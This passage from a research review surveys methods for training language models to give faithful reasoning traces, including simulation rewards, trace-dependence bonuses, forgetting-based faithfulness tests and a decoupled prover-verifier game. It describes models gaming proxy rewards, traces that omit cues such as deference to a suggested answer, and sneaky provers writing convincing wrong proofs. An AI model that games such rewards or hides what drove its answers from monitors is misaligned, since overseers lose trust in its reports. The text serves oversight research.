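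Results in the general setting were much weaker. The simulator's predictions improved by about two points, and not at all on MMLU questions. On two of the other four datasets, the traces themselves became more useful. Before training they added 1.5 points to the simulator's accuracy, and afterwards they added 2.4 points on one dataset and 3 on the other. On the remaining two, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, even without a trace.

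That last result is a mild case of Goodhart's law. The reward is for correct predictions, and a model can earn it by becoming more predictable as well as by explaining itself better. Hase and Potts' comparison with a simulator that has no trace at least shows when the model is becoming more predictable. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat faithful reasoning as one form of consistency between a model's answers. They warn of degenerate solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and suggest combining consistency training with ordinary rewards for being helpful and specific.

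Models trained in one setting did not improve in the other. A model that has learned to admit that it deferred to a professor may therefore be no better at explaining how it would judge a related case.

### A bonus for using the trace

A developer could also reward a model for relying on its trace, using edits like those of Lanham and colleagues. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tried this on an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. It should speak about 13 per cent of the time, for instance when the group has accepted a wrong deadline.

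They used Qwen3-8B, which can decide with or without a reasoning trace. Without one, it spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With one, it did so at 23.2 per cent. The reward in training was

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependent)

where "correct" is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. "Dependent" is 1 if cutting the trace short changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. A right decision thus earns 1.3 points if it depends on the rest of the trace and 1 point if it doesn't.

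The bonus had no clear effect. On a measure of decision quality that gives equal weight to speaking and silence, the model scored 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training that rewarded only correct decisions, and 0.549 and 0.500 after training with two versions of the bonus. Mendi and Bent treat these scores as indistinguishable because repeated runs with the same reward differed so much.

Nor did the model rely more on what its trace said. To test this, Mendi and Bent compared two edits of the original model's traces. Cutting the trace halfway changed 27.7 per cent of decisions, which on its own looks like evidence that the reasoning matters. But replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the usual format, which pushed the model back towards its habit of speaking. The content of the first half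 accounted for the difference:

content effect = changes with filler − changes after cutting

This was 12.6 points before training. After training with the bonus, it was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three runs. Without the bonus, it was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0.

The reward is a poor proxy because of how its formula assigns the bonus. If the model rightly stays silent, and cutting the trace makes it speak only because the cut breaks the format, it gets the bonus whatever the trace contained. If the first half of the trace already gives a good reason for silence and the model stays silent after the cut, that is evidence that it used the reason, but it gets no bonus. More bonuses mean that more decisions change after cutting, which *lowers* the content effect unless filler also starts to change more decisions.

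Mendi and Bent suggest that the model could get more reward by depending on the presence of a reasoning trace instead of its content, and they call this a form of Goodhart's law. The flaw in the reward is clear, but they did not show that the model exploited it. Training may instead have been too weak, because its updates came from differences in reward between eight responses to the same prompt, and about 15 out of 16 of these groups had no such differences in the original set-up. Decisions also did not improve in a run with five to ten times as much usable signal.

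After training with the bonus, the traces seemed to give better reasons for speaking, but their content had no more effect on the decision than before, so anyone who judged the traces by reading them would have been misled. A classifier labelled the reason each trace gave, such as correcting a fact or defining a term, and the label matched the right category 47.4 per cent of the time, up from 37.8 per cent before training. The labels are unreliable, however, as two people who sorted the same traces agreed on only 38 per cent of them.

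### Asking for steps that matter

A developer might try prompting a model to use its reasoning before training it to do so, but in one test prompting had little effect. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge the sentiment of 100 texts and to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary and what would change without it. They then deleted one step at a time. Deletion changed the answer for 15.4 per cent of steps, compared with 14.1 per cent under the standard prompt, although the model wrote an average of 17.6 steps instead of 12.3.

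This result comes from one model and one easy task, but it is clear enough. The standard prompt gave 11.9 per cent in a second comparison, so the 1.3-point difference is smaller than the difference between two measurements of the same prompt. A prompt that asked for the indicators of sentiment one by one did raise the figure to 20.6 per cent, but accuracy fell from 95 to 76 per cent.

Prompting works somewhat better for disclosure. When Hase and Potts described their simulation test to the large Qwen model, its traces became more useful to the monitor, but training still beat the best prompt by 25 points.

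Basu and Chakraborty also tried rewarding a model when deleting a random reasoning step changed its answer. Their trial, which they describe as preliminary, used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 200 maths problems. They compare methods by average reward, which doesn't show whether the trained model's steps mattered more to its answers.

Such a reward could also discourage good reasoning. A careful model might work out a sum and then check it by another method. Deleting a step from either calculation wouldn't change the answer, so the test would count both calculations as unnecessary. The model could get a higher reward by leaving out the check, or by spreading a result over several sentences so that deleting any one of them changes the answer.

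### Training on one measure and testing on others

Testing a model on measures that played no part in the reward can show whether training improved more than the chosen proxy. Sun and colleagues built the FaithMATE framework to do this. They sample several traces for each question, score them on one measure of faithfulness, and use the highest- and lowest-scoring traces as a pair for direct preference optimisation. They also try training the model simply to imitate the best trace. Then they test the trained model on the other measures.

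Four of the measures are versions of Lanham and colleagues' edits. A fifth, CC-SHAP, checks whether the same words in the question most affected both the answer and the trace. It required so much computation that it was used only for testing.

The sixth measure changes the network's weights, or parameters, instead of the text. Researchers take one step of a trace, train the model to forget the knowledge in it, and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the step probably contained something the model relied on. The score is the share of steps for which this happens. Sun and colleagues call this *parametric* faithfulness, and call the kind measured through the text *contextual*.

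They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about science and one about logic. Adding up their results for both sets gives:

| Trained on | Tested on | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four edits | The other three edits | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| One of the four edits | Forgetting | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Forgetting | The four edits and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |

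The last row leaves out the imitation-trained version of one model on the logic questions, because that training had gone badly.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the relationship between the two kinds of faithfulness is asymmetric, and that the forgetting test is the more reliable target. The last two rows are too close to support this alone. They also rely partly on how much the gain varied with the edit used in training. On the logic questions, training on filler produced about 79 per cent of the gain in the forgetting score that came from training directly on forgetting, while training on early answering produced only 23 per cent. The first and last rows differ more clearly, showing that a model did better on the edits after training on forgetting than after training on a different edit.

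Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases, which suggests that these tests don't all measure the same property. A model does well on added mistakes if its answer changes when the trace changes, and on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same when only the wording changes. The training seems to have made some models sensitive to wording as well as meaning. A developer who reported only the added-mistakes score would have called these models more faithful.

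Combining trained models did not remove the conflict. When Sun and colleagues merged the weight changes from early-answering and filler training in a Llama model, the model's early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, its filler score rose from 0.15 to 0.38, and its added-mistakes score more than doubled. But its paraphrasing score, which should be zero, moved further from zero, from −0.022 to −0.040.

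The gains from single measures averaged only 0.020 with direct preference optimisation and 0.013 with imitation, on scales that run up to 1, so many of the improvements counted in the table must be slight.

Before training, one model chose a spa trip as a good strategy to improve health but wrote that a spa might not improve health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implied rest, which was good for health according to the question. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the shared gains on the edits to better agreement between the trace and the answer. But Wen and colleagues' models also learned to stop arguing against their own answers, which made their wrong answers more persuasive. Consistency can make a trace more faithful, more convincing or both, and these tests don't fully separate the two effects.

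None of the six measures checks whether a trace leaves out a cue. Sun and colleagues excluded the cue test because its results depend heavily on how researchers identify an acknowledgment. The forgetting test examines only knowledge that the trace mentions, so it can't detect the student's remark if the trace omits it. Testing on held-out measures is a good way to catch a model that has learned to satisfy one test, but not if all the tests miss the same kind of unfaithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the FaithMATE work, concludes more broadly that no single measure is enough for every task.

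### Separating the solver from the explainer

All these methods put pressure on the text that the model uses to reach its answer. A developer could instead leave that text alone and have another model write the explanation. Kim and Lee do this in their *decoupled prover-verifier game*, which they designed to avoid the original game's loss of accuracy.

They first train a *solver* on maths problems, rewarding only correct answers, then freeze it. A *translator* reads each problem and the solver's solution and writes a new solution for a smaller verifier to check. In its helpful role, the translator is rewarded for keeping the solver's final answer and convincing the verifier. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must write a convincing solution that ends in a different one. The rest works as in the original game.

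When the solver is wrong, the helpful translator has to keep the wrong answer. A perfect verifier would reject the translator's solution, which is what a user would want. Kim and Lee prove that at an equilibrium where the verifier moves first, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution. Real training only approximates such an equilibrium.

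On 1,024 new arithmetic problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached 22.3 per cent. Some of that gap may be because the model in the original game had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee saw the translations become shorter and more structured over the rounds, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily.

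They report that the translator is 99.8 per cent "faithful", but by this they mean only that the translation ends with the same answer as the solver's solution. It need not follow the solver's steps, let alone the computation inside the solver's network. If the solver recalls that 8,051 is not prime and the translator adds the factorisation 83 × 97, the translation still counts as faithful. If the solver writes "the student suggested C, so I'll go with that" and C happens to be right, the translator can replace this with sound chemistry. That translation also counts as faithful, and the verifier might even score it higher than the original.

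Using a separate translator has one advantage for faithfulness. Only the translator is trained to write checkable proofs, so the solver's own trace remains as informative as answer-only training left it. A developer could give users the translation and auditors the solver's original trace.

### What each grader has to know

The methods differ in the information they need beyond the text of the rationale, and that largely determines what they can miss:

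| Method | What the grader needs | Main extra cost | What a model could still get away with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Simulation Training | The model's answer to an altered question | More answers, a simulator and rewriting | Omitting an influence that no altered question varies |
| Bonus for using the trace | The right decision, and the decision after a cut | Another decision for each response | Needing a trace but not its content |
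| Training on the forgetting test | Access to the model's weights | A round of forgetting for each step | Omitting anything the trace never mentions |
| Decoupled prover-verifier game | The right answer and the solver's answer | A translator and a verifier | Giving a valid proof unrelated to how it got the answer |

Giving a reward model information about what changed the answer requires the same altered prompts as Counterfactual Simulation Training. The mutual-information reward doesn't require altered prompts or correct answers, but any trace that predicts the output can earn it. Not grading traces requires no extra information, but it can't teach a model to report something it has never reported.

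Hase and Potts provide a small version of their method that costs about $6 and takes two and a half hours, so cost is not the main obstacle, at least at the scale of these experiments. In a single run, this version raised the monitor's score for a 20-billion-parameter model from 47 to 82. The forgetting test is much more demanding. Sun and colleagues found nearly all their measures too slow to calculate during training, so they scored the traces beforehand. The forgetting test is also hard to apply to code and maths, because making a model forget a number or an operator in one calculation could damage its other calculations.

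The greater obstacle, as with Ferreira and colleagues' remedy, is that someone has to think of the influences to vary. Training on some influences therefore has to improve how the model reports others. Hase and Potts' results on unseen cues are the best evidence here that it can. But those cues were the same general kind as the training cues, and the method largely failed when a cue pointed away from an answer instead of toward one.
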